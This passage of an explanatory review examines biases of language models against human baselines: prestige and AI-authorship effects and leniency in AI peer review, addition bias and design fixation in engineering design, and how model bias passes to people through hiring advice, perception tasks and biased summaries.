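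| QwQ 32B | 22.7, 9.8, 67.5 | 49.8, 29.6, 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3, 6.2, 78.5 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2, 7.4, 67.4 | – |

All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities. Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that post-training may hide the preference without removing it. Rounding is a simpler explanation, because it hides small differences whether or not anyone has trained the model to be fair. The researchers could have distinguished between the two explanations by testing base models, but they did not.

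These percentages show the direction of the bias but not its size, since a difference of 0.01 in the soft rating counts as much as a difference of 2. Simulated decisions better indicate its practical importance. In an earlier version of the paper, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) set a threshold score for acceptance and checked how often adding a university changed the decision. With Gemini, adding a lower-ranked university turned 17.5% of acceptances into rejections, compared with 10.3% for a highly ranked one. Adding a highly ranked university turned 16.7% of rejections into acceptances, compared with 10.3% for a lower-ranked one. The university's rank changed the outcome for about 6 or 7 papers in 100.

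The models also responded to other signs of status. Every model rated an author with 100 publications at top venues higher than one with none in at least 20% of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. Gender effects were smaller and differed in direction between models. Some reviews mentioned the institution openly, as in "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

### Studies that found little or no prestige bias

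*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) reports that affiliation bias was largely absent. Five open models read 200 published papers on organ transplants and guessed which quarter of the journal rankings each paper's journal was in. Each model saw every paper with no affiliation, with a prestigious one and with a less prestigious one. The affiliation had no statistically significant effect on any model's guesses.

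The test was not very sensitive. With 200 papers for each affiliation, the margin of error on a difference between two shares near 50% is about 10 percentage points. Llama 3.3 put 48 of the papers with the prestigious affiliation in the top quarter and 41 of those with the less prestigious one, a difference of 3.5 points that could easily be real or due to chance. The models were also poor at the task, choosing the right quarter 25% to 35% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Any bias would be hard to see in a model that mostly answers "second quarter" or "third quarter" whatever the paper.

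The transplantation study also cites an experiment by von Wedel and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 judged 30 abstracts under 30 affiliations. Acceptance rates differed by 1.7% between more and less prestigious affiliations, compared with 12.5% in earlier research on people. The model's bias appears smaller, but the model and the people judged different abstracts.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review*, also found no prestige effect in two open models that reviewed 165 ICLR submissions. Qwen2.5-VL gave submissions an average score of 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with invented, obscure ones. Pixtral-Large gave 7.13 and 7.08. These differences are 0.8% and 0.7% of the score, about the same size as the penalties that Howell and colleagues count as evidence of bias. Although the two studies reach different conclusions, both are consistent with a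 very small effect on scores, which only the larger experiment could distinguish from zero.

### Whether the human and model figures are comparable

Some of the results can be compared using the factor by which prestige multiplies the odds of a favourable recommendation. For the finance paper and GPT-4o-mini, anything other than rejection counts as favourable here.

| Judge | Comparison | Odds multiplied by |
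|---|---|---|
| Conference reviewers | Top university: name shown or hidden | 1.58 |
| Conference reviewers | Famous author: name shown or hidden | 1.63 |
| Finance reviewers | Nobel laureate or no name | 3.2 |
| Finance reviewers | Nobel laureate or unknown author | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prestigious or less prestigious university | 1.08 |

The human and model results aren't fairly comparable, although the model's bias looks much smaller. The conference experiment compared shown names with hidden ones, the finance experiment compared two people at the same university, and the GPT-4o-mini audit compared universities. The papers also differed, because GPT-4o-mini was judging work that had already passed review at a leading journal, and it rarely recommended rejection for any author. Howell and colleagues point out that prestige could matter more for a borderline submission.

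They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model amplifies, mirrors or weakens the human bias, because no people reviewed the same manuscripts. *Justice in Judgment* has the same limitation. Both audits show a bias in the same direction as the human one, so it is probably not new.

A proper comparison would give people and models the same unpublished papers with the same affiliations. Reusing an old experiment would be risky, because a model may have memorized who wrote a published paper. GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of the ten PNAS papers, even with the names removed, until the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts.

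Some responses to prestige may also not be biases. A reviewer can't repeat most experiments, and an author's record may be evidence that the results are reliable. Howell and colleagues reply that the affiliation in their audit carried no information, because the text was identical in every version. But that was true only because they had assigned affiliations at random, and nothing in the model's input showed this. The stronger objection to using prestige is that peer review is supposed to judge the work itself, so an unknown author with an equally good paper should have the same chance.

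### Apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers

Automation may add biases unrelated to an author's reputation. For example, AI reviewers may favour AI-written papers, a form of AI–AI bias. Laurito and colleagues' experiment with paper abstracts could not settle this, because people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for such favouritism in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They estimated the share of AI-written text in each document from its vocabulary, and counted a document as AI-assisted if the share was above 15%. The table shows the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10.

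| Paper | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Papers received higher scores in AI-assisted reviews whether or not the papers themselves were AI-assisted, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. The result was almost the same after Sharma, Joachims and Dean adjusted for subject area.

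These averages compare different papers, and the AI-assisted papers that received AI-assisted reviews may have been better than those that received human reviews. The researchers therefore compared the two ratings of each of the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. AI-assisted reviews gave AI-assisted papers ratings 0.34 points higher than human reviews did, and gave human papers ratings 0.24 points higher. The apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers shrank from 0.38 to 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.058).

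To explain what remained, they sorted papers by quality, measured by the rating in one human review that they left out of the comparison. Among papers rated 3 or lower in that review, AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. The difference disappeared for better papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited more often from this general leniency toward weak papers.

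A rough calculation suggests that leniency is enough to explain the remaining gap. About 52% of the AI-assisted papers were in the weakest group, compared with 28% of the human ones. If AI-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to weak papers and nothing to the rest, the average bonus is

- 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.23 points for AI-assisted papers
- 0.28 × 0.45 = 0.13 points for human papers

The difference is 0.10 points, equal to the gap the researchers found, even though equally weak papers would get the same bonus whoever wrote them.

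Some favouritism is still possible. One analysis found that AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers of middling quality about 0.5 points higher than similar human-written papers. The comparison of reviews of the same paper did not confirm this, but each of the two middle groups contained fewer than 70 AI-assisted papers. The detector may also have missed text by models other than OpenAI's.

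Model reviewers may favour papers written entirely by a model even when people do not. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers gave such papers higher scores than matched human papers. People then judged the 15 pairs in which models had favoured the AI paper most. They preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33%. With two judges for each pair, that is only 17 choices against 10, and selecting the most extreme pairs makes disagreement between people and models more likely.

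Baumann and colleagues kept the research the same and changed only the writing. They gave a model the paper and an earlier AI review and told it to rewrite the paper, which raised the scores from AI reviewers by 0.45 points. Because the model had the review, however, it may have addressed the criticisms as well as changing the style.

### Leniency towards weak papers

Reviews written entirely by models are much more lenient than reviews by people who use models. Sharma, Joachims and Dean had GPT-4o review papers from ICLR 2025, and it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7. Its ratings were higher than those of human reviewers by 1.6 points for human-written papers and 2.2 points for AI-assisted papers. Among accepted papers, the gap was about 0.7 points for both groups, so here too the apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers came from the weaker papers.

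Other models show the same pattern. Alharbi compared human scores with those of Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, which read only the text of each anonymous paper.

| Group of papers | Average human score | Average model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rejections | 3.4 | 7.0–7.2 |
| Borderline | 5.4 | 7.0–7.2 |
| Clear acceptances | 6.8 | 7.0–7.2 |

The models hardly distinguished between good and bad papers. Alharbi also inserted errors into 55 of the papers, such as a result in the abstract that contradicted a table. The models found 12% of these errors with an ordinary prompt and 22% when told to check for inconsistencies. Nobody asked human reviewers to find the same errors, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

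Giving a model examples does not fully solve the problem. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5-mini a sample paper for each possible rating, choosing papers whose human reviewers had all agreed on that rating. GPT-5-mini still overrated weak papers, though its ratings of strong ones were close to human ratings.

GPT-4o can be too generous as a reviewer and too strict as an area chair. When Sharma, Joachims and Dean gave it all the reviews for each of 230 papers and asked it to decide as an area chair, it accepted 19%, while the real area chairs had accepted 47%. The conference had also accepted every paper that GPT-4o accepted. Excessive agreeableness from post-training could explain the generous reviews but not the strict decisions. Both may occur because the model lacks information about how conferences use their rating scales.

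Models make reviews more generous, but unevenly. They raise the scores of weak papers more than those of strong ones, and only some papers get a reviewer who uses a model. A conference that accepts a fixed share of papers therefore can't correct for this simply by raising its threshold. In *The AI Review Lottery* (2025), Russo and colleagues estimated the effect of AI-assisted reviews at ICLR. According to Zhu and colleagues, the study found that at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted, and that these reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper and raised its chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

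That advantage is small, but it depends on whether a reviewer used an LLM, which should not matter. The leniency is measured against human scores, so it cannot be an amplified form of leniency in those scores. It is better evidence that models create biases than that they amplify human ones, although a person who drafts a review with a model still decides what score to submit.

### Similar reviews and weaker predictions

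Conferences assign several reviewers to a paper partly so that they will notice different things. Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers do this. They measured the similarity of reviews by comparing vectors, as Caliskan and colleagues had done for words.

In a simulation with 60 papers, AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. AI reviews were also more alike across different papers, with an average similarity of 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.55 for Claude, compared with 0.47 for human reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

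The difference was much smaller in the real ICLR reviews (0.486 for AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest). Reviewers use different models and prompts, and some edit the output, which probably makes real AI reviews more varied than simulated ones. Some of the other reviews may also have been AI-assisted.

Similarity matters because averaging several reviews cancels out errors only if the errors differ. If n reviewers make errors of the same typical size, and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

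variance of one reviewer's error × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the scores of four reviewers cuts the variance to a quarter if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). If ρ is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of its original value, which makes the four reviews equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers and only 0.15 between AI and human scores. If the models partly agreed about real quality, 0.49 overstates the correlation of their errors, but the low correlation with human scores suggests that much of their agreement was about something other than what people valued.

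AI scores also predicted decisions less well than human scores did. Baumann and colleagues compared the two on 8,015 papers that had at least one human and one AI review. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one (the AUC). It was 0.82 for human scores and 0.71 for AI scores, where random scores would give 0.5.

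This comparison favours people for two reasons. Area chairs base their decisions partly on the human scores, and they may give less weight to reviews that look AI-generated. The average paper had about four reviews, and only about one in five reviews was AI-generated, so the human average usually combined more opinions. AI scores agree less with the decisions than human scores do, but the decisions are an unreliable measure of quality. Tomkins and colleagues report that another machine-learning conference sent some papers to two separate committees, and the results implied that a second selection would have accepted only 38% to 64% of the papers accepted the first time.

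### The AAAI-26 pilot

The best evidence in favour of AI reviews comes from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. The system wrote them all in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

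The system assessed each paper in five stages, covering its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then criticised and revised its own draft. In tests on published papers with inserted errors, it found substantially more of the errors than the same kind of model did with a simple prompt.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one human or AI review. They rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest advantages were 0.67 for identifying technical errors and 0.61 for raising points the respondent had not considered. AI reviews did worse on the other three because they gave too much weight to minor issues, made more technical errors of their own and offered more unhelpful suggestions. 54% of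 respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

The survey was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews were AI-generated. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and they had more reason to resent a human review, which came with a score that could get their paper rejected. However, committee members also preferred the AI reviews, though less strongly.

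The pilot's results do not contradict the evidence on leniency and prestige, because the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and the authors were anonymous. The AI reviews also did not replace any human reviewers. About 47% of the committee members who responded said that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said that it had missed points a person would probably have noticed. Only 14% said that it had changed their view of the paper.

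## Engineering design

Engineering design turns a need into a product, from the first ideas through the choice of materials to working prototypes. The biases researchers have studied in design are mostly preferences for certain kinds of solutions, such as those that add parts or rely on familiar ideas, whereas biases in lending and peer review mostly affect who gets a loan or a publication. These design biases seldom single out a group of people, but they can make products more complicated, more expensive or more alike.

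Few design problems have one right answer, so researchers need other ways to detect a bias. They count how often solutions add or remove parts, measure how much the ideas in a set differ, or compare ratings with those of experts.

### Addition bias

People who want to improve something tend to add to it and overlook what they could take away. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments on this tendency, known as addition bias. People were less likely to notice a helpful removal when the instructions did not mention removing anything, when they had only one chance to see the drawbacks of adding, and when they had more to keep in mind. According to UVA Magazine's *adding complexity when we should be subtracting it*, people in a Lego task tended to add pieces even when removing one piece would have been quicker.

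*More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) tested whether language models prefer adding to removing. In one task, models had to make a tower of five Lego bricks and a tower of four the same height, using as few pieces as possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick to the shorter tower in all 1,000 trials, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76% of its valid answers. Llama 3.1 70B removed a brick from the taller tower 98% of the time. In another task, models revised their own summaries of a text, and GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened 98% of its summaries. These results don't support the abstract's conclusion that every model prefers adding. Both Lego solutions take one brick, so neither is a mistake. The study also didn't give the tasks to people.

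Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, supplied the human baseline. In one task, people and models described how to make a pattern on a 4-by-4 grid symmetrical by filling or emptying as few squares as possible. In the other, they edited a summary and had to make it longer or shorter by a minimum number of words. For half of the participants, adding and removing took equal effort. For the rest, removing took less effort. In the summary task, for example, this second group had to cut at least 6 words or add at least 18. The table shows how often each group added.

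| Task | Who answered | Added when both took equal effort | Added when removing took less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, first study | People | 66% | 29% |
| Grid, first study | GPT-4 | 54% | 69% |
| Summary, first study | People | 57% | 39% |
| Summary, first study | GPT-4 | 78% | 91% |
| Grid, second study | People | 69% | 40% |
| Grid, second study | GPT-4o | 96% | 96% |
| Summary, second study | People | 63% | 50% |
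| Summary, second study | GPT-4o | 99% | 94% |

The last column is the best measure of the bias, because adding was the less efficient choice there. People added 29% to 50% of the time and the models 69% to 96%, so the models amplify the human bias. The mechanism may also differ, because people added much less often when removing became easier, whereas GPT-4 added more often and GPT-4o hardly changed on the grid.

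GPT-4 was so bad at the grid task that its answers may not reflect a real choice between adding and removing squares. It produced a symmetrical pattern less than 4% of the time, while people did so at least 75% of the time. GPT-4o's written instructions were usually wrong too, but it also drew the finished grid and got that right in 61% to 73% of cases. When removing squares took less effort, GPT-4o still added them in 95% of its correct grids, compared with 29% of people's correct answers. Failing the task therefore doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's bias. The human figures also have a weakness, because the second grid experiment kept only 309 of 772 participants after excluding unusable answers.

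Uhler and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from language, because words such as "add" and "more" are more common than "subtract" and "less". Consistent with this, asking GPT-4 to "improve" the summary rather than "edit" it raised the share of longer versions from 76% to 96%. The experiments did not include base models, so they cannot show whether the bias came from pretraining or post-training. Both GPT models date from before 2025, and Llama preferred removing bricks, so the bias is not common to all models.

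### Design fixation

Design fixation is the tendency to stay with a first or familiar idea and explore too few alternatives. In experiments, human designers who see an example solution tend to repeat its features in their own designs. Similarly, some search agents settled on the answer in the first document they saw.

A related human weakness is functional fixedness, the difficulty of seeing that an object can do something other than its usual job. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) gave people and GPT-4 problems that required using objects in unconventional ways. The average person was slightly worse than GPT-4 at finding a correct solution, possibly because of functional fixedness. People did better overall because GPT-4 seldom recognised that a problem had no solution. GPT-4's advantage in finding solutions may mean that it has less of this bias, but broader knowledge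 could also explain it.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* that models have a design fixation of their own. They attribute human fixation to habit and reluctance to make an effort, and the models' fixation mainly to unbalanced training data, but also to model architecture and poorly written prompts. In their experiment, ten novice designers used ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to design office chairs. The researchers compared the 96 designs with 105 chairs from the Red Dot design contest and concluded that the models' fixation limits novelty and variety.

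The contest entries are a poor human baseline for this purpose. Novices wrote the prompts and chose which designs to submit, so a lack of variety could come from them as well as the models. The researchers had also shown the novices a method for combining two concepts, which may have steered them towards similar ideas. A fairer test would be to show people and models the same example and count how many of its features each copied. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether fixation in models is inherited, amplified or new.

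### A prototyping contest

Fixation and addition bias can both affect a real project. *ChatGPT as an inventor* (Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues, 2024) describes an October 2023 contest in which six teams of two had 48 hours to build a device that fired a foam dart as far as possible. Five teams were master's students in mechanical engineering. The sixth was two recent graduates who built the device but let ChatGPT make all the decisions.

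The ChatGPT team came second with a shot of 14.8 metres. The winners reached 37.7 metres, and the other four teams between 0.1 and 8.1. Each team had only one shot, and cold weather had weakened the rubber parts in two of the students' designs.

ChatGPT first recommended a launcher powered by compressed air, which the winners also used. When its team couldn't find parts that fitted together, ChatGPT switched to a spring without suggesting that they make a connector on the workshop's 3D printers. Ege and colleagues think it abandoned a promising idea too early. They may be right, but another team's compressed-air launcher fired only 6.6 metres.

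With the spring launcher, ChatGPT made the opposite mistake. When the distance stopped improving, it suggested adjusting and testing the same design further. It proposed a different mechanism, powered by elastic bands, only after the organisers had the team ask for one. That launcher didn't shoot straight, and the team went back to the spring.

ChatGPT also added complexity, for example by using a motor to pull out the firing pin when a person could have pulled it by hand. One of the student teams did the same, although it worked in the same room and may have copied the idea. The contest is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT adds more complexity than people do. The researchers also did not count how often the student teams dropped a workable concept at the first obstacle, so there is no human baseline for abandoning ideas early. A single contest with a 2023 model can only suggest biases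 to test for.

### The range of ideas

Engineers often want many different ideas before they choose one. In *Do Large Language Models Produce Diverse Design Concepts?*, Ma, Grandi and colleagues compared 4,000 designs by GPT-4 with 500 that online workers contributed to a 2019 study. The designs addressed five problems, such as frothing milk and folding towels.

The researchers represented each description as a vector of 384 numbers and compared sets of 50 designs. They used four measures of variety:

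- the average distance from each design to its nearest neighbour
- the average distance from each design to the centre of the set
- the volume of the smallest shape without dents that contains the whole set
- a score that falls when designs are near-duplicates

The measures can disagree. Suppose each design is a point on a line. A set at 0, 0, 10 and 10 has an average distance of 5 from its centre, but its nearest-neighbour distance is 0 because every design has a duplicate. A set at 3, 4, 5 and 6 scores 1 on both measures. The first set spans a wider range but contains only two different designs.

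The workers' designs were more varied than GPT-4's for all five problems. Changing the temperature had no consistent effect. Telling GPT-4 that it was an expert at far-fetched ideas made its designs more varied, but telling it that it was a design expert did not help much. The most effective method was to have GPT-4 write 50 designs and then expand each one with more detail and reasoning. This step elaborated on existing ideas, so part of the original gap may have come from GPT-4's brief descriptions rather than a lack of different ideas.

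The comparison is also between GPT-4, which usually produced its 50 designs in a single conversation, and a large pool of workers. One person asked for 50 ways to froth milk might also repeat themselves. The result is good evidence that replacing a crowd with GPT-4 would narrow the range of ideas, but not that GPT-4 has a narrower range than an individual designer.

More recent models have a similar problem. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, on 81 design tasks with 25 prompts. Some prompts followed established creativity methods, and others had the model sort its ideas into categories and then look for ideas outside them. It measured novelty as the distance from ideas the same model gave in response to plain prompts. Every creativity method increased novelty, but short prompts that called for wild or unconventional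 ideas tended to increase it more than elaborate ones.

Adding a surprising adjective to the task also increased novelty. This is weaker evidence of creativity, because the adjective changes the task. Ideas for a frightening irrigation system will differ from ideas for an ordinary one even if the model is no more inventive.

None of the methods stopped different companies' models from producing similar ideas, most of which involved digital technology. Carichon and colleagues compare this with human fixation, but they did not have people do the same tasks, so their study can't show whether the models' ideas are more alike than people's would be. Engineers who all read the same textbooks might produce similar ideas too.

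All these results assume that distances between vectors match differences that people would notice. *Exploring Human and Language Model Alignment in Perceived Design Similarity* (2025) describes a way to check this, using people's answers to questions such as whether design A is more like B or C. Its results suggest that text alone may miss some details people use to compare designs, so a program that compares only descriptions could rate two machines as similar even if they work quite differently.

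### Choice of material

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Material Selection*, Grandi, Patawari Jain and colleagues (2024) asked 136 professionals to rate nine materials from 0 to 10 for 16 uses, such as in a lightweight safety helmet or a corrosion-resistant underwater component. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, Mixtral and MechGPT, a model with extra training on the mechanics of materials.

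The models tended to rate materials higher than the professionals did, especially steel and plastics. With a simple prompt, the models' ratings averaged 0.45 standard deviations above the professionals' mean. The professionals' ratings had an overall standard deviation of 3.3 points, so the difference was probably no more than about 1.5 points.

Grandi and colleagues write that the models scored materials 3 points above the experts, but that figure is the average size of the error in either direction. It includes disagreement among the experts. If half of them rate a material 3 and the other half 7, a model that answers 5 matches their average but still has an average error of 2.

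Some of GPT-4's ratings differed widely from the professionals' ratings. It rated wood for a lightweight underwater component 5.5 points higher than they did, and steel for a lightweight helmet 4.6 points lower. It also rated elastomer, a rubbery material, 6.2 points higher for the grip of a lightweight kitchen utensil. Rubbery grips are common on kitchen utensils, so the professionals may have rated elastomer too low.

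The models' ratings also depended less on the purpose. Mixtral gave titanium a 9 for almost everything. Asking for all nine ratings at once brought GPT-4's and Mixtral's ratings closer to the professionals', perhaps because it led the models to compare materials. Having GPT-4 explain its reasoning first nearly doubled its average overrating, from 0.45 to 0.82 standard deviations.

The professionals' ratings are both the standard and the human baseline, so any systematic departure from them counts as a new bias. A different baseline could change that conclusion, since engineering students might also overrate steel and plastics. All three models date from before 2025.

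### Models as judges of designs

If a model can judge designs as well as an expert, engineers can screen thousands of sketches cheaply. *AI Judges in Design* (Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on 934 sketches of milk frothers, which two experts and three trained novices had rated from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. The AI judges were versions of GPT-4o and two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3. Most received nine expert-rated examples before rating a new sketch.

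Experts disagree with each other, so the researchers did not expect a model to match them perfectly. In most of the nine tests, a judge passed if its agreement with an expert was no more than 20% worse than the two experts' agreement with each other. For creativity, for example, the experts' ratings differed by an average of 1.26 points, so a judge passed if its ratings differed from an expert's by no more than 1.2 × 1.26 = 1.51 points on average.

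One of the nine was an equivalence test. Such a test starts from the assumption that two judges differ by at least some margin, here 1 point, and requires evidence against it, because failing to find a difference does not show that they agree. The judge passes if the data rule out a gap of 1 point or more, in either direction, between its average rating and the expert's.

In one run, o3 rated creativity 0.57 points higher on average than the first expert. With about 875 sketches left for testing, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.49 to 0.65. The interval lies entirely between −1 and 1, so o3 counted as equivalent to the expert. But it also excludes zero, so o3's ratings were reliably higher.

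Passing the equivalence test requires only a similar average. One novice's creativity ratings agreed with the first expert's no better than chance, yet the novice passed four of the nine tests, including this one. The model o3 also passed four against this expert, but passed seven against the second.

The AI judges were most like the experts in rating creativity, which the two experts agreed on least. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement on creativity was only 0.24, and o3 agreed with the second expert just as much. The experts agreed most about usefulness, where the AI judges passed an average of only one to four tests. In a smaller set of 143 smartphone holders, three experts rated how well each design suited 3D printing. The third expert passed all nine tests against each of the other two, while o3 averaged 5 against one and 7.3 against the other.

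The o3 judge rated the milk frothers as more useful than either expert did, but so did all three novices. Its overrating is a new bias relative to the experts, but the novices were biased in the same direction. A company that would otherwise use trained novices to rate its sketches may therefore gain nothing by avoiding o3 because of this bias.

None of these was a paired test, so an AI judge's ratings could match experts' on average and still favor longer text, as other LLM judges' ratings do. To check, researchers would need to have both the AI judge and experts rate the same milk frother with a short description and with a long one.

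## How model bias passes to people and back into models

A human baseline is most useful when people make their judgements independently of the model, and they no longer do once they work with it. In the bank example, loan officers favoured group A by 5 percentage points and the model by 12. If the officers consulted the model for a year and their own gap grew to 11 points, someone repeating the comparison would conclude that the model had inherited its bias rather than amplified it, although only the officers had changed. If the bank then trained its next model on their decisions, that model would learn the larger gap.

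A feedback loop would form if users adopted a model's bias, wrote and made decisions that reflected it, and later models were trained on the results. The evidence is strongest for models influencing people and weakest for that influence reaching later models.

### A small bias enlarged and passed on

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad than happy, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65.3% of new sets as "more sad".

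Another 50 people did the task alone and then with the network. On each trial with the network, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time when they worked alone. With the network, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, rising to 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers.

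Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network, and also misled some participants about whose answers they were seeing. Each version had 50 participants.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 3.9 |
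| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 (not statistically significant) |

The network therefore influenced people both because its answers were more biased and because they knew it was an AI.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers but switched 3% of them to "more sad", its bias was also 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. Zhao and colleagues described the same shift to the majority answer.

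Practice had also reduced the first group's bias, from 56.7% "more sad" answers in the first quarter of the task to 51.9% in the rest. The network learned from all the answers together, so it retained a bias that people were already correcting.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms had about equal influence, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

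The last experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed White men. People were asked which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

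These experiments show that a bias can pass from people to a trained system and on to other people. They did not test whether the bias would then pass back into a model, because the researchers never trained a second network on the answers of people who had worked with the first. Those people leaned towards "more sad" by about 6 points, twice as much as the original group but much less than the network's 15. A second network might have enlarged the bias again. The face network was not an LLM, and nobody knows how long the effect on people lasts.

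### Following biased hiring advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how biased advice affects hiring. They had 528 people choose applicants for 16 jobs. Each time, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The résumés came from two White men, two similarly qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one unqualified applicant. Anyone who rejected the unqualified applicant had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, so every such choice favoured one group. The analysis covers 1,526 choices.

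The researchers simulated the AI advice so that they could control its bias. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés, and also tested an equal bias in the opposite direction. Severely biased advice always favoured the same group. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| Advice | Advice favoured White applicants | People favoured White applicants |
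|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

People had no detectable preference of their own, but when the model's advice was moderately biased, they adopted its bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They were therefore not just using the advice as an excuse to act on an existing prejudice.

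In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson says that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. Even when the bias was severe, people followed the AI's advice about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and 85% for low-status ones. People who noticed no bias but rejected one recommendation in ten for other reasons would have produced a similar result, so the shortfall from 100% is weak evidence that people recognised the bias and resisted it.

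Thinking the advice was poor did not fully protect people from its influence. Among those who called it poor, severe bias against White applicants still reduced the share of choices favouring White applicants for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand seemed to make people choose more applicants who did not fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

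The participants were online volunteers. Professional recruiters might be more careful, though hiring experience made no detectable difference. The result matters because many employers rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes. Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review.

### Changing the tone of a review

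A model can influence people without recommending anything, by changing the tone of what they read. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26% of cases, for example from positive to neutral. In the same study, 70 people read either product reviews or models' summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The paper describes this as 32% more likely, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which means they were 62% more likely to say they would buy.

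The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes in tone, so this is not the effect of a typical summary. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025), reports the changes in 1,000 reviews of electronics. GPT-3.5-turbo made 7.9% of the reviews more positive and 8.1% of them less positive. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, made 10.7% of them more positive and 23.8% of them less positive. The most common change for every model was from positive to neutral, which would probably discourage buyers.

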